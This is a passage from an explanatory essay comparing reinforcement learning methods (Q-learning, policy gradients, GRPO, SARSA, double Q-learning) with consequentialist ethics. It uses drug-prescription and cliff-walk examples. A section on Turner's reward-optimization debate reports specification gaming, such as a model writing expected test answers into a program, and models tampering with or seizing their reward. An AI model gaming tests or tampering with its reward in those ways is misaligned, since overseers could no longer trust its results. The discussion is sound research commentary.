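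The last step uses the conditional mean again, because Q(a) is the average of G over episodes in which the agent takes action a. The program can therefore act, observe the return G, and change θ by αG∇ln π(a) without knowing Q. In longer episodes, it makes this change for every step, using the return from that step onward.

So each update weights the action by the return that followed it. Suppose the policy stores one preference per drug and prescribes each drug with a probability proportional to *e* raised to that preference. All three preferences start out equal. For this policy, a return of G after drug B changes B's preference by ⅔αG and each of the others by −⅓αG. With α = 0.01, a cure by B raises B's probability from 33.3% to 35.6%, and a death lowers it to 15.5%. The cure raises B's preference by 0.067, while partial relief from A raises A's by only 0.053, so a single update reinforces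 a gamble on B that succeeds more than it reinforces the sensible choice of A.

The updates match the expectable ranking only on average. Averaged over cures and deaths, each prescription of B changes B's preference by −0.3. Averaged over all possible prescriptions and outcomes, one update raises A's preference by about 0.118 and lowers B's and C's by about 0.059 each. The averaging happens in θ, as thousands of small changes accumulate, and the program never stores the number −45. Luck cancels out only to the extent that there are enough of these changes. For one learner in 32, the first five patients given B will all recover, and each recovery will make that learner more likely to prescribe B.

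Engineers reduce the noise by subtracting a *baseline* from the return. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. A common baseline is an estimate of the state's value from a *critic*, a learned value function used to evaluate a separate policy's actions during training. Under the policy that picks drugs at random, the state is worth about −27.3. Relief from A then counts as 35.3, a death as −72.7 and a cure by B as 37.3, so the lucky cure still gets slightly more credit than relief from A.

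### When the estimates converge

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the method finds the true optimal values under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next.
- The learner keeps a look-up table, with a separate entry for every pair of state and action.
- Rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1. (The proof extends to undiscounted problems in which every episode is bound to end.)
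- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Every entry in the table then converges to Q*(s, a) with probability 1.

Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the step-size condition, since their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on fail it because they shrink too quickly, and the learner may never recover from a bad run at the start. A constant step of 0.1 also fails, and the estimate never stops moving. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the condition already includes the requirement of infinitely many trials, because a finite number of steps, none larger than 1, can't add up to infinity. That requirement is strong, but Watkins and Dayan say that no method could guarantee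 an optimal policy with a weaker one.

Estimates built from other estimates end up correct because of discounting. Suppose the worst error anywhere in the table is 10 and γ is 0.9. The next state's value is multiplied by 0.9 in the target, so the average target for any entry is wrong by at most 9. Once the whole table has moved to such targets, the next ones are wrong by at most 8.1, and so on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof of this in which the shrinking errors guarantee that the estimates can settle on only one table, and the diminishing step sizes control the noise from random outcomes.

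Large neural networks break most of these conditions. A network computes all its estimates from the same weights instead of storing a separate entry for each state, so an update for one input also changes the estimates for others. A chess program will never encounter most positions even once, let alone infinitely often. Its training stops after a finite number of steps. In many applications, the input also leaves out facts that affect what happens next. Bounded rewards are about the only condition engineers can easily meet.

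Sharing weights can not only slow learning but also make value estimates diverge. For example, suppose a network with a single weight w values one state at w and the next at 2w. All rewards are zero, so both true values are 0, and the network could represent them exactly with w = 0. With γ = 0.9, a step from the first state to the second gives a target of 1.8w for the first. With α = 0.1, the update multiplies w by 1.08. If training uses only that step, a weight that starts at 10 exceeds 20,000 after a hundred updates. Updates at the second state would pull w back towards zero, and the learner would make them if it trained on its own complete episodes. The failure requires shared weights, bootstrapping, and data that contain states in different proportions from those the policy would produce. Practical systems often combine all three and still learn well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee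 that they will.

### Learners that choose their own data

Even with a look-up table, the requirement to keep trying everything conflicts with the aim of earning a high return during learning. Suppose a new drug, D, earns 10 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. Its expected reward is 9, which is better than the 8 that drug A always earns. A learner tries each drug once and from then on prescribes whichever has the higher average so far. After one failure in n trials, D's average is 10 − 20/n, which is below 8 if n is less than 10. The learner therefore switches to A if D fails in any of its first nine trials, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. It never switches back, because A's average stays at 8 and D's average can't change while D isn't prescribed. If the learner overrates D, the error is corrected, because it keeps prescribing D and further results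 bring the average down to 9.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*. They showed that repeating whatever has succeeded creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and new ones. Slower learning reduces the bias. If a learner starts with an estimate of 10 for D and uses a step size of 0.05, one failure lowers the estimate only to 9, and the learner tries D again. But Denrell and March note that slow learners also persist longer with options that really are bad.

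The bias can arise even if the learner never completely abandons an option. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that takes two samples of an option whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more samples; otherwise it takes only one more. The expected value of its final average is −0.141, and the final average is below zero in 58.7% of cases. If the first two samples average 1, ten more bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, one more brings it up only to −2/3. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is −0.705. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows.

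*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) finds the same asymmetry in many standard algorithms for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) calls that title misleading, because the result applies only when the analyst fixes the option and the stopping time in advance. If the observed payoffs determine when sampling stops and which option the analyst then examines, the net bias can be positive.

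Bayesian learners avoid one fault of the plain average, which treats one bad result as if it were a long record. They start from a prior and change their estimates less when they have seen less. Denrell proves that they have no bias on average, in the sense that their mean final belief equals the mean of the prior. But if payoffs and prior are both normally distributed and better first impressions lead to larger samples, most learners still end up below that mean, while a minority end up far enough above it to balance them.

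The learner that gave up D chose the drug with the higher estimate, but it may still have acted wrongly by the expectable standard. Its evidence also included the fact that it had tried D only a few times. If many patients are still to come, the information gained from another trial is one of the expectable consequences of prescribing D, and a consequentialist has to count it. A learner that only compares the two averages leaves this out.

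The usual remedy is to make the learner *explore*, for example by choosing at random one time in ten. Exploration can also lower the average reward. In Jackson's original case, a learner that otherwise prescribes A but picks one of the three drugs at random for every tenth patient gives B and C to one patient in thirty each, and its average reward falls from 8 to about 4.5. The learner can let the rate of exploration fall towards zero, provided that it still tries every action in every state infinitely often, a condition that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Meeting this condition literally would mean giving infinitely many patients a drug that kills half of them. A great deal of reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, where this does no harm.

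### What an estimate summarises

The proof by Watkins and Dayan also shows what a value estimate is before it has converged. They imagine writing each step of experience on a card, with the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size, and stacking the cards in order with the newest on top. The bottom card holds the initial values. To find the value of drug B after the cure and the death in the earlier example, a player takes the top card and tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.1, the step size. On heads he receives the reward on the card, −100. On tails he throws the card away and tosses again for the one below, which pays 10. If that also comes up tails, he receives the initial value, 0. His expected payoff is

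0.1 × (−100) + 0.09 × 10 + 0.81 × 0 = −9.1

which is exactly the estimate that the update rule gave. In longer problems, heads also moves the player to the next state written on the card, and he continues with the cards beneath it. Watkins and Dayan prove that at every stage of learning, the entries in the table are the optimal values for this game. An estimate is therefore a correct expectation, but for a world made up of the learner's own past. They add that reusing old cards ties the values more closely to that particular sample. In the limit, the learner computes the best actions for the sample it has observed and not for the environment that produced it.

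In this sense an estimate summarises evidence, but it omits how much evidence there was. A value of −45 may come from two patients or from ten thousand, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to run another trial.

The average weights each outcome by how often it occurred in training. If B had been the cure in 99 training episodes out of 100, its average would have been 8.9, and the learner would have preferred it to A. The doctor reached the same figure when she was 99% sure of B for no good reason. Training frequencies weight the outcomes as her prior did, and the learner keeps those weights after training even if the real frequencies have changed.

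The summary also depends on the learner's inputs. Suppose each patient's file includes the laboratory test result. The average reward for B approaches −1 among patients whose test indicated B, and −89 among those whose test indicated C. The doctor would get the same values from Bayes' rule. The learner gets them just by sorting and averaging, because the share of each group that B cures approaches the posterior probability. (A designer who already knew the posterior could supply −1 or −89 as the reward and get the same averages with less noise.) If the file leaves out the test result, the two groups merge and the average is −45 again. More training won't separate them, and a warning about B in a manual won't change the program's estimate if the program never receives the manual as input.

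## Whether the agent evaluates acts, and which acts

Training produces estimates of expected return, but a trained agent need not use them when it acts. Some programs compare estimated values at every step. Others learned using values that their engineers later deleted, and some never had a learned value function. Expectable consequentialism may therefore provide a standard for judging what an agent does without describing how it chooses.

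### Where the evaluation happens

The easiest design to classify stores a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest one. In Jackson's drug case, such a program's table lists 8 for drug A and −45 for B and C, so the program prescribes A. It ranks acts by their estimated return, but nothing in its table represents a cure or a death. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) illustrates this with a program that learns to move through a grid of numbered squares. It comes to assign a higher value to moving east from square 23, because that move led to square 24, where another move east had earned a reward. The program stores this value but no record that square 23 leads to square 24. Researchers call this kind of learning *model-free*.

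A *model-based* program, or planner, learns what each action leads to and how much reward each result brings, and it calculates values when it has to choose. It can therefore adapt to a change faster than a model-free program. Suppose the hospital obtains an antidote that saves anyone the wrong drug would have killed, with a final value of 9. Once the planner's model includes the antidote, it recalculates drug B as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 and prescribes B to the next patient. The model-free program still has −45 in its table. With a step size of 0.1, it would need about 35 more trials of B to bring the estimate above 8, and a greedy program would never make them. Planning requires more computation, because the number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of states and actions. Many planners therefore search only a few steps ahead and use a learned value for the state they reach.

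A third design trains a policy with the help of a critic and then discards the critic. The deployed network receives a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each action, such as 98% for drug A. These probabilities don't measure the actions' values. Training pushes the probability of the better action towards 100% whether it is better by 53 points or by 1, so the 98% doesn't show how much better drug A is.

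Some methods for training language models also omit the critic. A language model generates its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often receives a single reward at the end. A critic for such a model is usually another large network, which predicts the final reward from the unfinished answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces this prediction with an average. The model generates several answers to the same question, and the program subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, the mean is 0.25, so correct answers count as 0.75 and incorrect ones as −0.25. The mean is a Monte Carlo estimate of the question's value under the current policy, and the program does not use it again after the update.

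In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same credit. If a correct answer contains a blunder that the model later fixed, training reinforces the blunder as much as the correction. Training distinguishes the two only on average over many answers, because blunders appear more often in answers that fail. If all the answers sampled for a question succeed or all fail, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from that question.

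DeepSeek's original version of GRPO also divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, which turns 0.75 and −0.25 into about 1.73 and −0.58. If p is the probability of a correct answer, this division multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so with large groups the updates raise 2 arcsin √p, on average, instead of p. Going from 1% to 2% on a hard question then counts for about four times as much as going from 50% to 51% on another, although both add the same amount to expected reward. Some engineers leave out the division.

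Papers published in 2025 disagree about whether critics for language models are worth training. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that critics trained on mathematical reasoning were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in a solution. They got better results by having the model complete each partial solution several times and averaging the rewards. *VAPO*, from researchers at ByteDance, attributes poor critics to how engineers had trained them. After changes that included training the critic before the policy, their system scored 60 on a mathematics competition where a critic-free method with the same base model had scored 50. Some of the changes did not involve the critic, so the ten-point difference doesn't measure the critic's contribution alone.

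| Design | What supplies values in training | What the design evaluates when the agent acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy choice over Q-values | Learned action values | The stored value of each action |
| Planning with a model | Learned outcomes and rewards | The predicted outcomes of each action |
| Policy with a discarded critic | The critic | Nothing |
| GRPO | The mean reward of a group of answers | Nothing |

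A network may learn to evaluate acts even if its design includes no step for doing so. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can plan by listing the options, predicting what each would lead to and picking the best by whatever standard it has learned. Training will reinforce this if it earns reward. A network may also do something similar without writing it down.

### The unread pamphlet

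The householder who refused Tuberculosis Aid without opening its pamphlet acted rightly by expectable consequentialism but not by reasonable consequentialism, because he had made no estimate. A policy network may be in the same position when it prescribes drug A, which is the best drug on the evidence, without estimating anything.

But the householder would have refused any charity, so his refusal didn't depend on which one it was. The network prescribes A because of what happened to thousands of earlier patients. It is more like a man whose mother read hundreds of such pamphlets and taught him which charities to turn away. He makes no estimate at the door either, but his habit depends on the estimates his mother made.

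Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (2024) gives a condition that separates these two men. It holds that an agent ought to *control for* choosing the best option, which means that the agent's success must be fairly robust across variations in the situation. The householder would have refused even if the pamphlet had described an excellent charity, so he controls only for keeping his money. A network that has learned from patients' files meets the condition to the extent that its prescriptions change when a file changes in a way that matters.

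Cushman describes an experiment in which a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food, eats until it has lost all interest in food, and then returns to the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again. A model-free learner would do this because it attaches the high value of pressing to the lever and not to the food. Such a learner can avoid the mistake if its inputs include how full it is and it has pressed the lever both hungry and full, because it will then store a different value for each state, but this rat had practised only while hungry.

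Whether the network satisfies reasonable consequentialism depends partly on what counts as the agent. The whole training system reached an estimate before acting, at least when there was a critic, but the deployed network did not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes *dual consequentialism*, which avoids having to choose one verdict by giving "right" two senses. An act is objectively right if its consequences are best, and morally right if it has the best reasonably expected consequences. The householder's refusal was only objectively right. The same is true of a network's good choices if "reasonably expected" means expected by the network itself.

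### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

An agent that evaluates its options may still not rank them by reward. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not, in general, come to value reward above all else. He limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, though he expects similar conclusions for many model-based ones. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

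He reasons from the update rule, by which a reward changes the network so that whatever computation led to the rewarded action becomes more likely in similar situations. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens the computations active at that moment, such as those for recognising and grasping trash. The robot may later learn that the button exists, and it could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has made it choose actions for the sake of the button. It may even have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash in the can.

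The convergence proofs for Q-learning seem to contradict this, since they guarantee a policy that gets the most reward possible, even if that means pressing the button. Turner replies that the proofs assume the agent tries everything. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an algorithm that met the proofs' conditions would lead the agent to go there and take it. Real agents don't explore like that, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

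Another objection is that training selects for agents that earn high reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent receives reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching the goal and reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who want many other things.

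The replies on the Alignment Forum mostly discuss how closely reward and task match in practice. Paul Christiano argued that an agent will learn to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two match perfectly in training, which is an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes answered that they need to match only in the first examples. By the time they diverge, the agent may already want the task done and be capable enough to avoid situations that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if reward and task almost always agree and differ only when the agent seizes control of the reward. He found it less plausible if they differ slightly everywhere. An agent that learns from human ratings can nearly always do slightly better by working out which action the rater will score highest. Byrnes granted this, other things being equal, but noted that details of the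 algorithm can favour one policy over another that earns slightly more reward.

Finnveden's point is hard to answer for language models, which people often train on ratings, and Turner has since moved towards it. In a December 2025 essay, he withdrew one of his original arguments, that an agent early in training can't yet think about reward and so can't have such thoughts reinforced. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes it from *specification gaming*, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. Models often do this, but when researchers at Anthropic repeatedly gave a model the chance to rewrite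 its own reward function, it almost never did. Turner concedes that this result covers only tampering with reward. Nobody can reliably tell whether a model chose an ordinary action for the sake of reward, and a model that writes "to get higher reward" may just mean "to do well".

The dispute matters less for the comparison with consequentialism than it may seem. A robot chooses by expected consequences if it predicts where each action will leave the trash and picks the one that leaves the least on the floor, whether or not it cares about the button. The good it pursues is tidiness, not reward. If Turner is right, an agent can follow a consequentialist procedure without maximising the quantity its designers specified.

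He also denies that a reward function expresses how good outcomes are. His best example is *reward shaping*, where engineers reward intermediate steps to speed up learning, as a dog trainer gives treats for half a trick. Nobody thinks half a trick is good in itself. In such cases the reward is a teaching aid, so anyone who judges the agent's acts by expected return has to use the return the designer cares about rather than the one in the code.

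### Cached values and moral rules

In psychology, Cushman (2013) and Crockett (2013, *Models of morality*) both suggest that model-based planning resembles consequentialist judgement, while model-free values, which a learner stores and reuses, resemble the judgement of someone who follows moral rules. If so, contrary to the usual comparison, a program that acts on a table of Q-values resembles a rule-follower rather than a consequentialist, even though every number in the table is an average of past consequences.

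Their main evidence concerns the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and few approve of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. Cushman argues that the outcomes favour acting in both versions, but that "push a person" also has a low stored value, because pushing has usually led to tears or punishment on playgrounds and in films, while flipping a switch has no such history.

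Some experiments support the idea that people attach value to actions themselves. Cushman and his colleagues had volunteers perform pretend harms, such as shooting an experimenter with a fake gun or hitting a doll against a table. The volunteers' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, although they knew nobody would be hurt. They reacted less when they watched someone else perform the same acts, which ought to bring injury to mind just as well. In a later study, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save five, even when they answered the two questionnaires two years apart. Their answers about how upset they would be to see a footballer break his leg predicted this judgment weakly or not at all.

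Crockett adds a third system, called Pavlovian, which reflexively withdraws from anything that predicts harm and can cut short a line of thought that reaches a bad outcome. She uses it to explain why people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect. If each life counts as 1, an act that saves five people and kills one has a full value of 5 − 1 = 4. Suppose the reflex halves the weight of everything on a branch that contains a death. If the death is a side effect, it has its own branch, and the total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If the death is the means of saving the five, the rescues are on the same branch, and the total is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

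She also warns that consequentialist and rule-based judgements match the two systems only superficially, and that rule-based judgements probably come from several systems interacting. A planner can also retrain stored values by simulating outcomes, so an aversion to pushing could weaken if pushing no longer caused harm in the agent's simulations. These stored values differ from the moral rules of a strict deontologist, who would not give up the rule against killing even if a run of killings had turned out well.

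Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, raises three objections. The first is that people learn to avoid many things without thinking them wrong. A burned child, for example, avoids stoves but doesn't condemn people who touch them. The second is that there is little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment judge the same act differently, as the theory would predict. The third is that Cushman's account of means and side effects depends on unsupported assumptions, because the brain would have to treat choosing the subgoal "harm a person" as an action with its own stored value.

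Ayars also discusses poisoning. Most people have no bad past experience of slipping a powder into a drink, but they condemn poisoning one person to save five. The theory can explain this only if people store values for abstract actions such as "poison a person". But this weakens the contrast between valuing actions and valuing outcomes, because an act counts as poisoning by virtue of what it does to the victim.

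Later experiments give the proposal some support without settling these questions. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people rely more on model-free learning when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harming themselves. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* applies the same mathematics to the choice between methods of moral reasoning. In one of its models, the learner stores a Q-value for following moral rules and another for weighing costs and benefits, and updates them according to how its decisions turn out. The learner may therefore come to follow moral rules without considering the outcomes of particular acts.

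### Procedures chosen by results

Consequentialists have long defended that combination. Pettit quotes Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that the end that makes acts right need not always be the end people consciously aim at. Pettit also lists Peter Railton's 1984 article among the modern restatements. Hooker (2020) says in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that nearly all consequentialists reject calculating expected values as the only way to make everyday moral decisions.

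Like Feldman, he points out that people often don't know all their options or the possible results, and he adds that the effort of finding out can outweigh the benefit. A man who loses 45 minutes a day walking to work while he spends months researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy would have done better to pick either. People also miscalculate, especially in a hurry, and they underestimate harms to others when they stand to gain. And if everyone knew that their neighbours would steal or break promises whenever they thought it would have better results, nobody could trust anyone. The procedure with the best results would therefore consist mostly of dispositions to follow familiar rules against violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking.

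Some of these reasons also apply to machines. Planning takes time and computing power, and a planner with a faulty model will make bad decisions. Reinforcement learning can be seen as a search for a procedure with good results, since it adjusts the policy towards higher return regardless of how the policy works inside. For a busy ward, a consequentialist might recommend a network that prescribes the right drug without evaluating anything.

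This reply protects the standard, but it weakens the claim that reinforcement learning puts consequentialism into practice, because a consequentialist could approve of a thermostat by the same reasoning. The trained policy differs from a thermostat in that the consequences of its acts shaped it during training, but this is a fact about its history, not about what happens when it acts. As *Two notions of a goal* points out, an agent whose training has ended only acts, while people learn and act at the same time. A person who follows a rule against lying can notice that the rule has begun to do harm and reconsider it, whereas a fixed network can do this only if it has learned to.

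### Scoring policies and scoring acts

Policy optimisation raises J, the expected return of the whole policy. A single act has a Q-value instead, which also depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. If the policy can be any function of the situation, the difference hardly matters, because the policy with the highest J takes an action with the highest Q in every situation it can reach.

Real policies have limits, so the two scores can disagree. Suppose nine patients in ten have a common form of an illness and the rest have a rare form. A new drug is worth 10 in the common form and −20 in the rare one, while the old drug is worth 5 in both. A small network processes the patients' files too crudely to tell the forms apart, so it has to prescribe one drug to everybody. The new drug gives it a J of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the old one gives 5, so training will select the new drug.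 For a patient with the rare form, the best policy available to this network prescribes an act 25 points worse than the alternative, although the file contains the information needed to identify the form.

That prescription is wrong under expectable consequentialism, though a theory that judged the rule would permit it. A policy resembles a rule that one agent follows everywhere, so in this respect policy optimisation is closer to *rule consequentialism*, the general form of rule utilitarianism, than to expectable consequentialism, despite its use of expectations. The resemblance is limited because Hooker's case for rules depends partly on other people knowing about them. For example, a reputation for keeping promises makes cooperation possible. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its policy, so trustworthiness brings no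 reward unless the simulation includes others who can learn what to expect from the agent.

Pettit would count even more among the consequences of an act. On his view, if a man helps a friend out of love, one consequence is that he gives the friend his love, which the same help from a colder motive would not give. A reward that depends only on observations and actions would be the same in both cases.

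### The cliff walk

A problem from Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how much a Q-value can depend on the agent's later behavior. An agent walks across a grid four squares high and twelve wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route goes up one square, along the cliff's edge and down again, for an undiscounted return of −13. The safest route goes along the top row, for a return of −17.

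During training the agent takes the action that looks best nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. It therefore steps in any particular wrong direction one time in forty. Q-learning's target contains the highest value in the next state, as if the agent would never slip again, so it learns that the edge is best. Another method, *SARSA*, replaces that maximum with the value of the action the agent really takes next:

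Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA is named after the five items in its update rule: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The next action, a′, is sometimes a step over the cliff, so SARSA gives squares near the edge low values and learns the safe route.

The edge route crosses eleven squares from which one wrong step is a fall. The chance of crossing them all without falling is about (39/40)¹¹, or 76%. After a fall, the agent has to start again and can fall again, so falls subtract roughly 32 points per episode on average. The top route takes four more steps, but a single wrong step can cause a fall only from its first square. SARSA therefore earns more during training, even though Q-learning has correctly learned the values of the best possible policy. If the random steps gradually die out, both methods end up on the edge route.

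Which values an agent should use depends on how it will behave. If it will keep taking random steps, falling is a reasonably expectable consequence of walking near the cliff, and expectable consequentialism favours the safe route. If the engineers switch off the random steps after training, the route along the edge is better, and SARSA's estimates still reflect random steps that the agent no longer takes.

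### The professor who won't write the review

Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. Frank Jackson, who devised the drug case, and Robert Pargetter discussed it in a 1986 article, and Pettit gives a short version of their example. A professor is invited to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, but he has a poor record, and if he accepts he will probably never write it. According to *possibilism*, he should accept, because accepting is part of the best available course of action. According to *actualism*, which Jackson and Pargetter defended, he should decline, because the right choice depends on what he would actually do after accepting.

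Suppose a finished review is worth 10, declining is worth 6 because someone else will write a duller one, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If there is a 20% chance that the reviewer will write it after accepting, accepting has an expected value of 2 under his actual policy, so he should decline. Actualism recommends accepting only if that chance is above 60%. Under the best policy, he writes the review, so accepting is worth 10 and he should accept. SARSA would learn a value of 2 for accepting, while Q-learning would learn a value of 10 once it had tried writing.

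Pettit doesn't discuss learning rules, and the parallel with them is imperfect. The random steps on the cliff are like a tremor that the walker can't suppress. Possibilists count only what an agent is able to do, so they too would keep such a walker away from the edge. The professor, however, is able to write his review, and critics of actualism object that it excuses him from a duty because of his own laziness. Pettit answers that the right choice depends on how much control the professor can realistically assume over his later self, which makes the choice partly a question of evidence.

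Learning complicates this because the professor's later conduct can improve. Each time he accepts and writes, training makes writing more likely, which raises the value of accepting. But as long as accepting is worth 2 and declining 6, training also makes him accept less often, so he gets less practice. If he stops accepting before his chance of writing passes 60%, he will keep declining, and the estimate of 2 will remain accurate because he no longer gets the practice that could change it.

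## Estimation error, and why choosing the maximum enlarges it

The professor's estimate of 2 for accepting the review was accurate, but most learned estimates contain errors. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the agent overrates it, so when an agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high.

### Three quantities

Suppose a new drug earns 10 when it cures a patient and 0 when it doesn't, and it cures 60% of patients. Its *true expectation* is 6. A hospital has tried it on three patients, who all recovered. By Bayes' rule, a doctor who began by treating every cure rate as equally likely should now put the chance of a cure at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, so the *estimate the data warrant* is 8. If a network is trained to fit the three results, the *network's output* will probably be 10, and it could be 10.7 if updates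 for other drugs have shifted the weights they share.

The doctor's estimate of 8 is too high only because her first three patients were lucky, and she couldn't have known that from her evidence. The network's 10 is a worse mistake, because three recoveries don't show that a drug never fails. An estimate of 10.7 is higher than the reward any patient can yield. Expectable consequentialism compares acts by the estimates the data warrant. If an old drug reliably yields 9, an agent that relies on the network's output will prescribe the new drug, even though the evidence favors the old one.

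### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is positive unless all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The highest estimate averages about 1.54, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate overestimates its value by about 1.54 on average.

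The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures for the disappointment, which is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for thirty options.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the effect is general, by comparing the option the agent chose with the one that is truly best. The agent chose the option with the highest estimate, so that option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

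The bias shrinks when the options differ clearly in value. If three actions are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributed to a simulation error.) If the actions are worth −3, 0 and 3, the bias is only 0.07.

The bias also shrinks when options share estimation errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each is equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overestimated 75% of the time, and the agent picks it. If the errors are always the same, the agent overestimates its choice half the time and underestimates it half the time, so the bias disappears.

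### How bootstrapping accumulates the bias

When all the options are equally good, choosing the most overrated one does no harm. But Q-learning also uses the highest estimate in the next state as part of its target for the previous action, so the error spreads to the estimates for earlier actions.

Suppose that taking the maximum adds a bias of c in every state, on top of any bias b that the action values already have. The target for an earlier action is then too high by γ(b + c), and the estimates settle where b = γ(b + c). Solving for b gives

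b = γc/(1 − γ)

With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bias is 9.9, about a hundred times the error in a single maximum. If the reward is 0.1 at every step and the process never ends, the true value is 10 and the estimate is 19.9.

The calculation assumes that c is the same in every state and at every update, and that the process goes on forever. In practice, c falls as the estimates improve, and it is small where one action is clearly best. Episodes also end, and if the agent has only ten more maxima ahead of it, the bias is about 0.95.

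A bias of exactly 9.9 on every action would also leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but an uneven bias can change it. Suppose one action leads to a state with a single option, correctly valued at 1, and another leads to a state with the ten worthless options from the earlier example. Ignoring discounting, the learner values the first action at 1 and the second at 1.54 on average, so it will usually prefer the worse one. These errors favour states with many options, or with options whose values are poorly known.

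### From Thrun and Schwartz to TD3

In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Thrun and Schwartz identified this effect as a major reason Q-learning often failed when engineers replaced its table with a neural network or another approximation. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.2 for five actions and ε = 0.3.

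They showed how this could stop a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose the robot earns 1 for entering the goal and nothing before that, so the move before entering should be worth γ. If the maximum is too high by 0.2, the robot estimates that earlier move at 1.2γ. With γ = 0.9, the estimate is 1.08, so the robot rates a position two steps away above one next to the goal. To avoid this, γ must be below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. In another of their worst cases, where the path has sixty steps with five actions at each, ε must be below 0.0094, less than 1% of the final reward.

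Thrun and Schwartz then tested several kinds of approximation on a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle. Even the most successful kind failed completely when γ was 0.98 or more. With one of the others, estimates often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposes a remedy that trains two tables, A and B, on separate experiences. To update A, the program finds the action with the highest estimate in A for the next state, but uses B's estimate of that action's value. It does the reverse to update B. If all ten actions are worth 0, the action with the highest estimate in A has an average estimate of about 1.54 in A but 0 in B, because the errors in B did not affect the choice.

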